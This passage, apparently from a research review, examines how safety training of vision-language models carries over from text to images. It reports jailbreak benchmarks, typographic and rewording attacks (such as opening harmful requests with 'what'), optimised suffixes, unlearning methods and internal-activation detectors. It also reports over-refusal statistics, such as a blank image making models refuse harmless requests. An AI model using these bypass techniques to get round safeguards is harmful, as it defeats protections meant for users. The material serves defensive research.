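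$$-0.5\,\ell(q_h, y_{\text{harm}}) + \ell(q_h, y_{\text{refuse}}) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid q_n)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q_n)\big)$$

Here $\ell(q, y)$ is the usual loss for answer $y$ to request $q$, $q_h$ is a harmful request and $q_n$ is a harmless one. Because of the minus sign, training makes the harmful answer less likely. The second term is ordinary refusal training. The third measures how much the model's answers to harmless requests differ from the original model's.

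The study used six datasets. The text-only model learned from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers, and TruthfulQA, a set of ordinary questions. The other four contain images. They are VQA-v2 (ordinary questions about photographs), FigStep, JailbreakV and Jailbreak in Pieces, which pairs altered images with prompts that refer to them. Chakraborty and colleagues used some of these to train comparison models. Llama Guard gave these attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

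| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailbreakV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Refusal fine-tuning, FigStep images | 61.1% | 38.2% |
| Refusal fine-tuning, JailbreakV images | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Text unlearning brought attack success below 8% on both sets, and to about 2% on LLaVA-1.6. It took 2.2 hours, while the runs with images took about 14. Three volunteers also judged answers to FigStep without knowing which model had produced them. By their count, success fell from 53.8% to 5.7% after text unlearning and to 4.6% after unlearning on FigStep itself. The carry-over is therefore

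$$\frac{53.8 - 5.7}{53.8 - 4.6} \approx 0.98$$

This is a rough figure, because each volunteer judged only 252 answers across all the models and benchmarks.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that adding images brings no benefit. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, because the image-based unlearning used only FigStep's 500 requests, which cover a narrower range of harm than PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers themselves attribute the lack of benefit to this narrow coverage. When they fine-tuned on the more varied JailbreakV images, the model did almost as well as the one trained only on text. Their refusal fine-tuning on FigStep also seems to have gone badly, since the volunteers still found 30.8% of attacks successful on the images used in training.

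The results tables don't include refusal fine-tuning on text alone, so it is also unclear how much of the success came from the first term of the loss. That term, $-0.5\,\ell$, falls without limit as the probability of the harmful answer approaches zero, so training can keep lowering the loss by pushing that probability down, even if this damages the model in other ways. The third term protects only the answers to harmless requests like those in the training set.

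Chakraborty and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on VQA-v2, with 68.2% before training and 68.5% after. But when *VLSBench* tried the same method, the model's output became repetitive and it scored 0 on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability. This may be because *VLSBench* updated all the weights, while the original study trained only small LoRA matrices. A variant whose first term levels off once the harmful answer becomes unlikely scored 26.7 on MM-Vet, compared with 29.8 for the model before this training.

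### Why text-only data failed in the VLGuard study

Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on an existing set of text-only refusals and compared it with the same model trained on VLGuard. Both runs included the same 5,000 ordinary examples. Phrase matching gave these attack success rates:

| Test | Original | Text-only refusals | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful typed request, no image | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
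| Same, with an instruction to begin by agreeing | 78.3% | 8.9% | 13.1% |
| Harmful typed request with a harmless image | 87.5% | 85.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmful image | 72.6% | 56.6% | 0.2% |
| FigStep | 90.4% | 87.0% | 0% |

The third row is the most surprising. The text-trained model answered 85% of harmful typed requests when they came with a harmless image, though it refused all the harmful typed requests that came without one. The no-image row uses different requests, so the two aren't perfectly comparable, but a failure to recognise harmful pictures can't explain this result. The model seems to have applied its new refusals only when there was no picture.

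The 5,000 ordinary examples may be the reason. They came from LLaVA's training data, in which most examples have a picture and all get an answer. In the text-only run, refusals never came with a picture, so the model could have learned to answer whenever a prompt includes one. VLGuard's refusals do come with pictures, which removes this shortcut. Zong and colleagues did not report a run that combined text-only refusals with text-only ordinary examples, which would have tested this explanation.

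Other studies avoided the problem, perhaps by accident. Chakraborty and colleagues used no pictures at all for text unlearning. Ding and colleagues took 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples from SafeRLHF and attached an all-black image to every one, so the presence of an image told the model nothing about whether to refuse. Strictly speaking, their training was not text-only, but the images carried no information. The results on FigStep were:

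| Study | Model | Images in training | Judge | FigStep success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Mostly with harmless examples | Phrase matching | 90.4% → 87.0% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | Volunteers | 53.8% → 5.7% |
| Ding and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Black image with every example | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0% → 3.6% |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | Black image with every example | Llama Guard 3 | 58.5% → 18.8% |
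| Ding and colleagues | InternVL2.5-8B | Black image with every example | Llama Guard 3 | 38.8% → 30.6% |

(Qwen2-VL's starting rate of 58.5% may be a slip, because it is identical to the model's score on an unrelated benchmark in the same table.)

These numbers depend on the judge. LLaVA-1.5-13B's starting attack success rate was 92.9% by Zong and colleagues' phrase matching but 50.0% by Llama Guard 3. Phrase matching tends to overcount successful attacks, so it could have hidden some improvement in the text-trained model.

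But the last three rows used the same judge and training data, so neither can explain the differences between them. Text-only training removed 93% of successful attacks on LLaVA but only 21% on InternVL2.5. InternVL2.5 did learn something from the text, since its attack success rate on JailbreakV fell from 18.6% to 6.4%. The base model therefore matters a great deal, although it isn't clear which of its properties are responsible.

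### Visual leakage

Many of the tests that seemed to show carry-over could be passed without looking at the image. *VLSBench* calls this visual safety information leakage. If a judge $J$ labels an image $I$ and typed text $T$ as safe or unsafe, an unsafe pair leaks when

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

For example, a picture about gambling might come with a request that mentions an online gambling site. A model given only the request would have enough information to refuse.

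To measure the problem, the study counted the image-text pairs that the judge labelled unsafe, then counted how many of those it also labelled unsafe from the text alone. In VLSafe, which pairs harmful requests with ordinary photographs, the two counts were 91.35% and 91.08% of all pairs. The gap was below one percentage point in all four datasets tested, so almost every pair that the judge labelled unsafe was already unsafe as text.

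This measurement used a vision version of Llama Guard 3 as the judge, and that model is poor at detecting visual harm. In a later check, it caught only 5 of 100 unsafe answers to requests whose danger depended on the image. A judge that misses so much would produce a small gap on almost any dataset. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gaps ranged from 0 to 5 points. Leakage was still very common, but the claim that the gap is less than one point is probably too strong.

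One of the four datasets was SafeBench, which comes from FigStep. FigStep's standard typed prompt is harmless, so it doesn't leak the harmful request in the image. The version in *VLSBench* repeats that request in the typed text. The two versions can be compared because Ding and colleagues reused the same text-trained copy of Qwen2-VL, and both studies used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. Attack success was 1.2% when the typed text repeated the request and 18.8% when only the image contained it. Some of the gap could come from other differences in test settings, but it suggests that leakage made this model look considerably safer.

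However, leakage can't explain all the carry-over to typographic attacks, because text-only training also brought LLaVA-1.5-13B down to 3.6% on the standard FigStep prompts. There, the model must have been responding to something in the image, such as the words drawn there or the fixed format, when it refused.

### Results without the leak

*VLSBench* presents a benchmark of 2,241 image-text pairs in six categories of harm. GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests to sound neutral without the image. In one example, the user asks about getting fast results with "this equipment", and the picture shows drugs and syringes. About 63% of the images came from an image generator and the rest from existing collections. GPT-4o and human reviewers then removed pairs that were mismatched or safe.

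The table gives the percentage of safe responses on two leaking tests and on VLSBench. GPT-4o counted a response as safe if it refused or gave a suitable warning. "Preference" means direct preference optimisation, and PPO is preference training with reinforcement learning.

| Model and training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| Text-only refusals | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
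| VLGuard | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| Text-only preference | 90.6% | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Image-text preference | 96.6% | 99.9% | 27.0% |
| Image-text PPO | 96.4% | 99.7% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 87.2% | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| Text-only refusals | 98.8% | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| VLGuard | 100% | 99.2% | 78.4% |

On tests where the text prompt reveals the harmful content of the image, fine-tuning on text-only refusals and fine-tuning on VLGuard both produced more than 95% safe responses. When the prompt didn't reveal it, LLaVA did better after training with images, but its responses were still unsafe most of the time. Even the PPO model missed the danger in almost two thirds of cases.

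Images don't fully explain the gap between the VLGuard and text-only rows, because the two datasets also contain different requests and answers. PPO also had 30,000 preference examples, while VLGuard has about 3,000. The preference rows make a fairer comparison, because the text-only version used the same 30,000 examples with the images removed. Training with images raised LLaVA's rate of safe responses by 20 points, compared with 7 points for training without them.

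Ding and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their multi-image dataset, MIS. They replaced each pair of pictures with a typed question that named the objects. InternVL2.5-8B then had these results:

| Test | Original | Text-only MIS | MIS with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIS, openly harmful elements, attack success | 80.1% | 34.0% | 0.2% |
| MIS, no openly harmful elements, attack success | 84.5% | 40.4% | 0.2% |
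| MIS, real photographs, attack success | 76.0% | 44.0% | 0% |
| SIUO, safe responses | 24.9% | 37.7% | 71.3% |

The carry-over from text to generated images is 0.58 in the first row and 0.52 in the second, so text-only training provided about half the protection. The carry-over is 0.42 for the 100 examples with real photographs.

MIS has no harmless pairs, so some of the advantage of training with images may come from over-refusal. On MSSBench, whose matched scenes control for this, the text-only model had a discrimination score of 14 points and the image-trained model 28. The text-only model answered appropriately in 99% of safe situations but gave a warning in only 15% of unsafe ones. Its sensitivity $d'$ was about 1.3, compared with 0.9 for the image-trained model. The text-only estimate is based on about three errors in 300 safe situations, so it could easily be too high. Still, the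 text-only model may give few warnings because its threshold for warning is too high, rather than because it is worse at telling the scenes apart.

### What happened with Qwen2-VL?

Qwen2-VL rose from 14% to 67% after text-only training, which doesn't fit the idea that such training works only when the typed words reveal the harm. Text-only refusals gave Qwen2-VL 83% of the improvement that VLGuard did, compared with 50% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

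VLSBench has no harmless counterparts, so a model could do well on it through general caution about images. But when Ding and colleagues tested the same text-trained copy on MSSBench, it answered appropriately in 99.6% of the safe situations, so it did not warn about every picture. It gave warnings in only 3.8% of the unsafe situations, slightly fewer than before training. A model can therefore do well on VLSBench and still miss almost all situational danger.

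The pictures may explain this difference. Many VLSBench images show something openly suspicious, such as a gun or drugs, and Qwen2-VL might connect these with the typed requests it learned to refuse. In MSSBench, the model has to infer more of the danger, as with the photographer standing on a railway track.

Another possibility is that the neutral wording still hints at harm. When *VLSBench* sent 200 of its typed requests to text-only language models, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe responses to 13.5% and Llama-3.1-8B to 20.5%. Refusal training might make a model react to the same faint hints more often. Testing the text-trained model without the images would help separate the two explanations, but the study ran this control only on models without added safety training.

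### When text-only training did better

On the half of JailbreakV that uses jailbreak prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely 93% of the time after text-only training, compared with 66% after VLGuard training. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the rates were 100% and 63%.

Many attacks in JailbreakV were first written for text-only models and rely on elaborate wording. VLGuard's requests are mostly plain, so the attacks differ from them more in wording than in images. Zong and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind when they told the model to begin by agreeing.

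Image-text preference optimisation reached 96% on the same part of JailbreakV, so images don't necessarily make training worse. The variety of requests probably matters more here than whether they come with images, as Chakraborty and colleagues also argued.

Text-only training can cause over-refusal too. After training on SafeRLHF, InternVL2.5 refused 27% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, far fewer than after VLGuard training but slightly more than after MIRage.

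### Newer tests of unlearning

Balaji and colleagues repeated text unlearning on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which connect images to the language model in different ways. FigStep's success rate, as judged by Llama Guard 4, fell below 0.5% on all three, so the 2024 result extends beyond LLaVA.

On LLaVA, the success rate fell from 86% to 1%, although the model's internal representations of harmful images hardly changed. Their similarity before and after training was 0.95, where 1 means no change. This suggests that training mostly changed how the model chose its answer rather than how it processed the image.

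The researchers then made 90 new typographic images in 11 styles and tried them on the same unlearned models:

| Model | Answers without a refusal phrase | Unsafe answers by Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.2% | 16.3% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 57.7% | 19.2% |
| IDEFICS-9B | 64.4% | 39.4% |

The true rates are probably between the two columns, because phrase matching tends to overcount and Llama Guard 4 missed 74% of the answers that humans had labeled unsafe from models after unlearning.

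Balaji and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that unlearning suppresses harmful answers without removing the underlying knowledge. The results do show that a near-zero rate on FigStep doesn't reliably predict performance on other typographic attacks. But besides changing the lettering, some of the new images used role play, obscured wording or other languages, any of which might also have worked as typed text. The comparison doesn't include results for typed versions of the same prompts, or for the same images before unlearning, so we can't calculate how much protection was lost or attribute the failures to visual form.

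Training carried over less well from images to text. After unlearning on harmful images, LLaVA still gave unsafe answers to 13.9% of 72 typed requests, as classified by Llama Guard 4, compared with 2.8% for InstructBLIP. The way a model joins images to text may therefore affect how well the training carries over, although these three models also differ in other ways.

Balaji and colleagues also propose CrossInf, which applies unlearning only to the parts of the language model that most affect behaviour in the other modality. A small set of images helps select those parts, but the model trains only on text. Llama Guard 4 classified none of the CrossInf-trained models' answers to the 90 images as unsafe, but phrase matching found no refusal in 47% of LLaVA's answers, 14% of InstructBLIP's and 4% of IDEFICS's. These results come from the best of several settings tried on the same images, so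 they are probably optimistic.

### Refusal directions learned from text

There is also more direct evidence that text and images share some of the machinery of refusal. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, recorded a model's internal activations on typed requests that it refused and on requests that it answered. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

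$$d = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}$$

They scaled $d$ to length 1 and used it to adjust the model's activations $h$ on images, without any further training:

$$h' = h + \alpha \langle h, d \rangle\, d$$

Here $\langle h, d \rangle$ measures how far the activation already points towards refusal, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5 to caption safe and unsafe images. At most layers, the adjustment made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, even though the direction came only from text.

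It also made them refuse many safe images. At one layer of Gemma 3, 96.4% of safe inputs got a refusal. The problem was that images of every kind pointed towards refusal. To see why this matters, split the activation into a part $m$ that all images share and a part $s$ that depends on the content:

$$\langle h, d \rangle = \langle m, d \rangle + \langle s, d \rangle$$

Suppose the shared part contributes 5, and the content contributes −1 for a safe image and 2 for an unsafe one. The totals are 4 and 7, so the adjustment pushes both images towards refusal. Subtracting the shared part leaves −1 and 2, which have opposite signs.

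D'Incà and colleagues estimated the shared part by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, so they needed no harmful images. Their full method, MARS, subtracts this average and then pushes only the activations that still point towards refusal. It raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on video jailbreaks by 59.4 percentage points, and they report little loss of ordinary performance across five models.

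These results show that a signal learned from text can help a model respond to visual danger, but they don't show that text-only fine-tuning will use that signal. MARS changes the model's activations while it answers and corrects for the presence of an image, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do explicitly. The captioning test is also an imperfect measure of safety, as it was in *DUAL-Bench*.

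## Has the model learned to recognise harm, or surface cues?

Chen and colleagues found that a model could use a surface cue in VLGuard, the first word of the request, to decide when to refuse.

### The word that opens the request

More than 80% of VLGuard's harmless requests begin with "what", and every request that begins with "share" is harmful. A model could therefore get many training examples right by answering "what" requests and refusing "share" requests, without using the picture or the rest of the request.

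To test whether LLaVA-1.5-7B had learned this shortcut, Chen and colleagues reworded harmful requests from VLGuard's test set to begin with "what" and harmless ones to begin with "share". Neither change should much affect a model that recognises harm. In the three-try column, an attack counts as successful if any of three rewordings works.

| Model | Harmful, original: attack success | Harmful, "what", one try | Harmful, "what", three tries | Harmless, original: refused | Harmless, "share": refused |
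|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 64.3% | 74.4% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.23% | 24.7% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.23% | 25.3% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |

With the original wording, the mixed model refused 99.8% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones, which gives a discrimination score of 95 points. With the misleading opening words, it refused 70.1% of the harmful requests and 91.8% of the harmless ones, so the score fell to −22. For example, it refused a harmless request to share the type of drink in a picture.

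The model still refused most of the harmful requests that began with "what", so it can't have learned to rely on the opening word alone. It may have used other words, the picture or some real notion of harm.

The effect also appears outside VLGuard. On MM-SafetyBench, three tries with "what" raised the mixed model's attack success from 0.6% to 49%. Chen and colleagues also tested harmless questions from SPA-VL in their original wording, and the mixed model refused 69% of them, compared with 15% for the untuned model. Its low refusal rate on VLGuard's harmless requests therefore poorly predicted how it would treat harmless requests from elsewhere.

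### How much of the change comes from the cue?

The untuned model was not trained on VLGuard, but rewording also raised the success rate of attacks on it, from 64% to 90% over three tries. Some of the increase in the tuned models therefore probably comes from rewording and repetition.

Rewording helped an attacker about as much before VLGuard training as after it, measured by the proportional drop in failed requests. In the untuned model, 35.8% of the harmful requests failed at first, and one rewording reduced this by 10.2 points, or 28% of the failures. In the mixed model, 99.8% failed at first, and one rewording reduced this by 24.4 points, or 24% of the failures. The comparison is imperfect because most of the untuned model's failures were irrelevant answers, while the mixed model's were refusals.

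Chen and colleagues also reworded the requests without "what", and these versions had little effect on the mixed model even over repeated tries. This shows that the word itself matters. But they don't report the same control for the untuned model, so "what" may work partly because LLaVA already tended to answer anything that looked like an ordinary question about a picture.

The results for "share" are much stronger evidence that refusal training taught the model a surface cue. The untuned model refused 0.4% of the harmless requests with either wording, and each request got only one try. Neither rewording nor repetition can explain why the mixed model's refusal rate rose by 87 points.

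The cue also depends on the dataset. VLGuard-tuned models tend to answer requests that open with "what", but a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on SPA-VL with reinforcement learning refused 79% of harmless questions when they opened with "what", up from 39%. We wouldn't expect this if "what" simply made requests sound more innocent. Opening harmful requests with "please", which rarely opens a request in SPA-VL, raised attack success on the same model from about 12% to 30% in one try and to more than 60% with many tries.

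Rewording a sentence usually changes more than its first word, so Chen and colleagues also masked one word at a time with a blank placeholder and measured the probability that the mixed model would refuse. Masking "what" in a harmful request raised this probability sharply, and masking "share" in a harmless one lowered it. These results are more direct evidence than rewording that the model uses these words, although the published examples don't show how large the effect is across the whole test set.

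The attack success rates may be somewhat too high because, once refusals were removed, the judge scored answers for detail and for whether they addressed the question and picture, rather than for harmfulness. If rewording made some requests milder, good answers to them would count as successful attacks. This doesn't affect the results for "share", which depend only on refusals.

So refusal training can teach a model a narrow verbal shortcut, but it's less clear whether it also teaches visual ones. Adding noise, blur or colour changes to the pictures left the mixed model's attack success at 54% to 55% after three tries with "what". But these changes leave the content of a picture intact, so a model that had learned what VLGuard's harmful pictures look like could also be unaffected by them.

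### Unlearning without refusals

Chen and colleagues propose replacing refusal training with unlearning, and they tried two methods, RMU and NPO. Training no longer pairs harmful examples with refusals, so the model can't learn to treat a word in the request as a signal to refuse.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) scrambles the model's internal activations on harmful material. Its loss is

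$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\, \big\| M_\theta(x) - c\,v \big\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request joined to a harmful answer, $M_\theta(x)$ is the activations in layers 4 to 6, $v$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its scale. Training moves the activations towards a random point, which gives the later layers little to build a harmful answer from. A second term keeps the activations on harmless examples close to the original model's. Chen and colleagues also had to add the ordinary training loss, because without it the models often became unstable or collapsed.

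NPO (negative preference optimisation) treats harmful material as the rejected half of a preference pair that has no chosen half:

$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to the harmful material, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\beta = 0.6$, the setting in the study, the loss starts at about 2.3, when the two models are identical. It falls to 0.75 once the current model's probability is a tenth of the original's, and to 0.20 at a hundredth. Because the loss levels off near zero, training has less and less reason to keep pushing the probability down. In the unlearning loss that Chakraborty and colleagues used, the term for harmful answers has no such floor.

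Both methods made the opening word matter much less:

| Model | Harmful, original: attack success | Harmful, "what", three tries | Harmless, original: refused | Harmless, "share": refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.23% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Accuracy on ordinary visual questions fell by about one or two points. Even with a tenth of the harmful examples, RMU held the attack success rate after three tries to 22%.

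But RMU rarely refuses. On the original harmful requests, 94% of its responses were irrelevant text and only 5% were refusals. For NPO, 46% were irrelevant and 51% were refusals. Irrelevant text prevents a harmful answer, but the user can't tell from it that the model has declined or why.

It also complicates the results on harmless requests, because the measure of over-refusal counts only refusals. If RMU had learned to treat "share" as a sign of harm, it might have answered harmless "share" requests with irrelevant text, and the 7.6% would not include those failures. The small loss of accuracy on standard visual questions doesn't rule this out, because those questions weren't reworded to begin with "share".

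Removing the refusals also leaves the correlation in the data, because training still treats harmful and harmless examples differently and "share" still appears only among the harmful ones. The results show that models trained with these methods relied less on the cue than refusal-trained models did, but not that they learned to recognise harm.

Chen and colleagues also tested a 20-token text suffix that an algorithm had optimised to make the model comply. Over three tries, it raised attack success to 5.5% on the mixed model, 4.1% on the post-hoc model, 3.9% on NPO and 2.3% on RMU. They conclude that the main weakness of refusal-tuned models is the learned correlation rather than vulnerability to optimised text. But they computed the suffix on the untuned LLaVA, using one harmful request, and reused it on the other models. Reused attacks often stop working after a model is trained further,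 as Schaeffer and colleagues found with images. A suffix optimised on each tuned model could succeed much more often.

### Does the presence of a picture work as a cue?

An attached image could itself be a cue, whatever it shows. Zhang and colleagues, whose blank white canvas made Claude refuse more sensitive-sounding requests, also tried it on harmful ones. The table gives the results for 100 requests of each kind, without and with the canvas:

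| Model | Sensitive-sounding harmless requests refused | Harmful requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

The canvas made three of the four models more cautious about both harmful and harmless requests, but over-refusal rose more than safety did. If we count every harmful request that got no harmful answer as a refusal, Claude's discrimination score fell from 70 to 37 points and GPT-4o mini's from 82 to 53.

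Extra caution about images may be reasonable if people attach pictures more often in risky situations, but it shouldn't depend on the colour or size of a blank canvas. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on the harmless requests was 22 points higher with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size, and Qwen3-VL-8B's was 16 points higher with a large white canvas than with a small one.

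A longer input doesn't explain the effect of size. When Zhang and colleagues padded the typed requests with neutral filler that took up as many tokens as the canvases, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 47% to 54% of the harmless requests, compared with 54% without padding and 73% to 86% with the canvases. They ran the model themselves without a separate moderation system, so the refusals must come from the model.

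In the three hosted models that showed an increase, telling the model to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of it. The canvas hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a system message that mentioned an attached file, with no image present, raised its refusal rate by 16 points compared with a similar message that didn't mention one.

In other models, adding a picture makes attacks more likely to succeed. A blank canvas raised attack success on Pixtral-12B from 48% to 81%, and on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 39 percentage points. LLaVA's result fits its training, which paired images with helpful answers rather than deliberate refusals. VLGuard training pairs images with refusals, and Ding and colleagues' white-image control suggests that this can make a model more likely to refuse when given any picture. So whether a picture raises or lowers attack success may depend on which answers were paired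 with images in training.

For most of these models, we can only guess whether refusal training taught them to rely on surface cues. Zhang and colleagues tested four hosted models and seven open ones as released, without adding any refusal training. Their experiment can show that a model responds to an irrelevant feature of an image, but not that it learned this from refusal examples. By contrast, we know which safety data went into the VLGuard-tuned and SPA-VL-tuned versions of LLaVA.

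Finding which visual feature matters is also difficult. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) held the harmful instruction fixed but could not isolate most image properties as causes. However, a difference in padding and borders coincided with a 19-point gap in attack success on one model.

### Does the content of the picture matter?

In the ten models that Li and colleagues tested, refusal depended mostly on the typed request and somewhat on the picture. Attaching a harmful picture to openly harmful requests lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 91% to 77% but raised Qwen3-VL-2B's from 86% to 96%.

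When the typed request was harmless, the presence of a photograph mattered more than what it showed. Averaged over the ten models, attaching a random harmless photograph raised the refusal rate by 11 points. Using a harmful photograph instead added only another 4 points. The photographs were unrelated to the requests, so a few of the responses counted as refusals may only have pointed out the mismatch.

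To find the neurons behind these refusals, Li and colleagues first looked for those whose activity differed between harmful inputs that a model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then set each neuron's activity to its average on harmless inputs and checked whether the probability of refusal fell. After three rounds, they had 48 to 130 neurons per model for harmful text, but at most 9 for harmful pictures.

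Silencing the text neurons lowered refusal of openly harmful requests by 43 points on average. It also lowered refusal of neutral requests paired with a harmful picture by 20 points, so the two kinds of refusal depend partly on the same neurons.

The few neurons found with harmful pictures behaved more like detectors of surface cues. Silencing them lowered refusal by 3 to 40 points on new pictures from the same collection. On a different set of pictures, refusal changed by less than 4 points in seven of the eight models that had such neurons, and in some models it increased. Li and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond to visual patterns specific to the original collection, in which 83% of the pictures came from a single source.

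A model could still recognise harm in pictures through a signal spread over many neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers removed directions from the internal activations instead of silencing single neurons. For harmful text, removing five directions had almost as much effect as removing a hundred. For harmful pictures, refusals fell by 33 points with five directions removed and by 53 points with fifty. The small number of picture neurons is therefore weak evidence that these models can't recognise harm in pictures.

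Like Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues used the models as released. Their results show what current models respond to, but not whether training on VLGuard or a similar dataset would create the same pattern.

### Can a simple classifier find attacks that the model misses?

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence that models can represent harm without acting on it in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. They trained a detector on the internal activations of LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and CogVLM, using no jailbreak attacks.

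The detector has two parts. At each layer $l$, a linear classifier takes the activation $e^l$ at the last input token and estimates the probability that the input is harmful:

$$C_l(e^l) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w_l^\top e^l + b_l)$$

The researchers trained these classifiers on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, using the same image generator for both sets of pictures. The second part is a small network trained only on harmless inputs to compress and reconstruct the list of probabilities $S$. The attack score is $\|\hat{S} - S\|_2^2$, where $\hat{S}$ is the network's reconstruction. An unusual pattern across the layers is harder to reconstruct, so it gets a higher score.

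Liang and colleagues tested the detector on six kinds of attack, including harmful flowcharts and pixel-optimised images. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing would give 0.5. Across the six attacks, AUROC averaged 0.98 for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and 0.97 for CogVLM. On average, the layer classifiers rated attacks as less harmful than plain harmful requests but more harmful than ordinary inputs, so the attacks only partly hid the harm.

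Despite an AUROC of 0.98, the detector missed many attacks when Liang and colleagues allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless inputs. It caught an average of 49% of attacks on LLaVA, 76% on Qwen2.5-VL and 72% on CogVLM. It caught none of the MML attacks on any of the three models, although its AUROC on those attacks was between 0.88 and 0.96. They scored higher than most harmless inputs, but lower than the 1% that the detector flagged.

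The detector may also rely on surface cues. Its harmless test inputs came from a benchmark of general visual ability, while most of the attacks started from MM-SafetyBench, so a detector that only recognised flowcharts or unusual pictures could do well. Liang and colleagues partly addressed this by scoring harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics, which looked much like the other harmless inputs. A stronger control would be harmless requests in the same formats as the attacks, such as a flowchart for baking bread or an ordinary question with a pixel-optimised image.

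Even if the activations contain information about harm, that information may not affect what the model does. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee and colleagues found directions in the activations that detected compositional harm with an AUROC of up to 0.99 but did not control refusal.

Researchers can also mistake a model's own decision for knowledge of what is actually safe. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) studied three models using closely matched safe and unsafe inputs. In one pair, the picture shows a railing at the edge of a drop, and the user asks about standing either behind it or beyond it. The models labelled each combination of picture and question as safe or unsafe. When the researchers copied internal states from one input into the other, the second input's label often moved towards the first's. This happened in earlier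 layers when they copied the states for the changed word or image region, and in later layers when they copied the state at the last input token.

A linear classifier on that last token predicted the model's own label better than the correct one, including in cases where the model was wrong. So a signal that researchers can read from the later layers may reflect the model's mistaken label rather than correct knowledge that it failed to use. This objection is weaker when Liang and colleagues' detector flags an attack that the model went on to answer, but they report results for all attack inputs together, including any that the model refused.

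Refusal training may be able to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning moved the activations for harmful requests towards each model's refusal direction, while those for harmless controls stayed close to where harmless requests normally lie. If the models had only become wary of the format, both sets of activations would probably have moved. The training also improved safety on 164 test items about dangerous situations, a domain absent from the training data. The tests didn't include typographic or pixel-optimised attacks, so this is evidence that the learning carries over to new situations, but not that it carries over to new attack styles.

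## Which changes to training widen the protection?

VLGuard trains a model on a few thousand refusals without stating what the refused requests have in common. Developers can encourage the model to learn a broader rule by changing the training examples, the loss, the reasoning that comes before the answer, or the skill they train.

### Variety in the examples

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, fine-tuned four models on only 200 examples from MM-SafetyBench, as a baseline for their own method. They then tested the models on new examples from the same benchmark and on three kinds of jailbreak. The table gives refusal rates on harmful inputs before and after this ordinary fine-tuning:

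| Model | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | Jailbreak templates | Persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25% → 37% | 5% → 0% | 28% → 32% | 46% → 54% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 29% → 84% | 0% → 0% | 32% → 49% | 69% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37% → 82% | 23% → 32% | 82% → 100% | 38% → 92% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 61% → 66% | 5% → 14% | 96% → 82% | 92% → 92% |

After training, LLaVA-1.6 refused most new examples from MM-SafetyBench but still refused none of the FigStep prompts. FigStep may not have been a wholly new style, because the MM-SafetyBench examples printed in the paper also have a harmful phrase written in the image. The percentages imply that there were only about 22 FigStep prompts, so the gains for Qwen2.5-VL and Llama amount to two prompts each.

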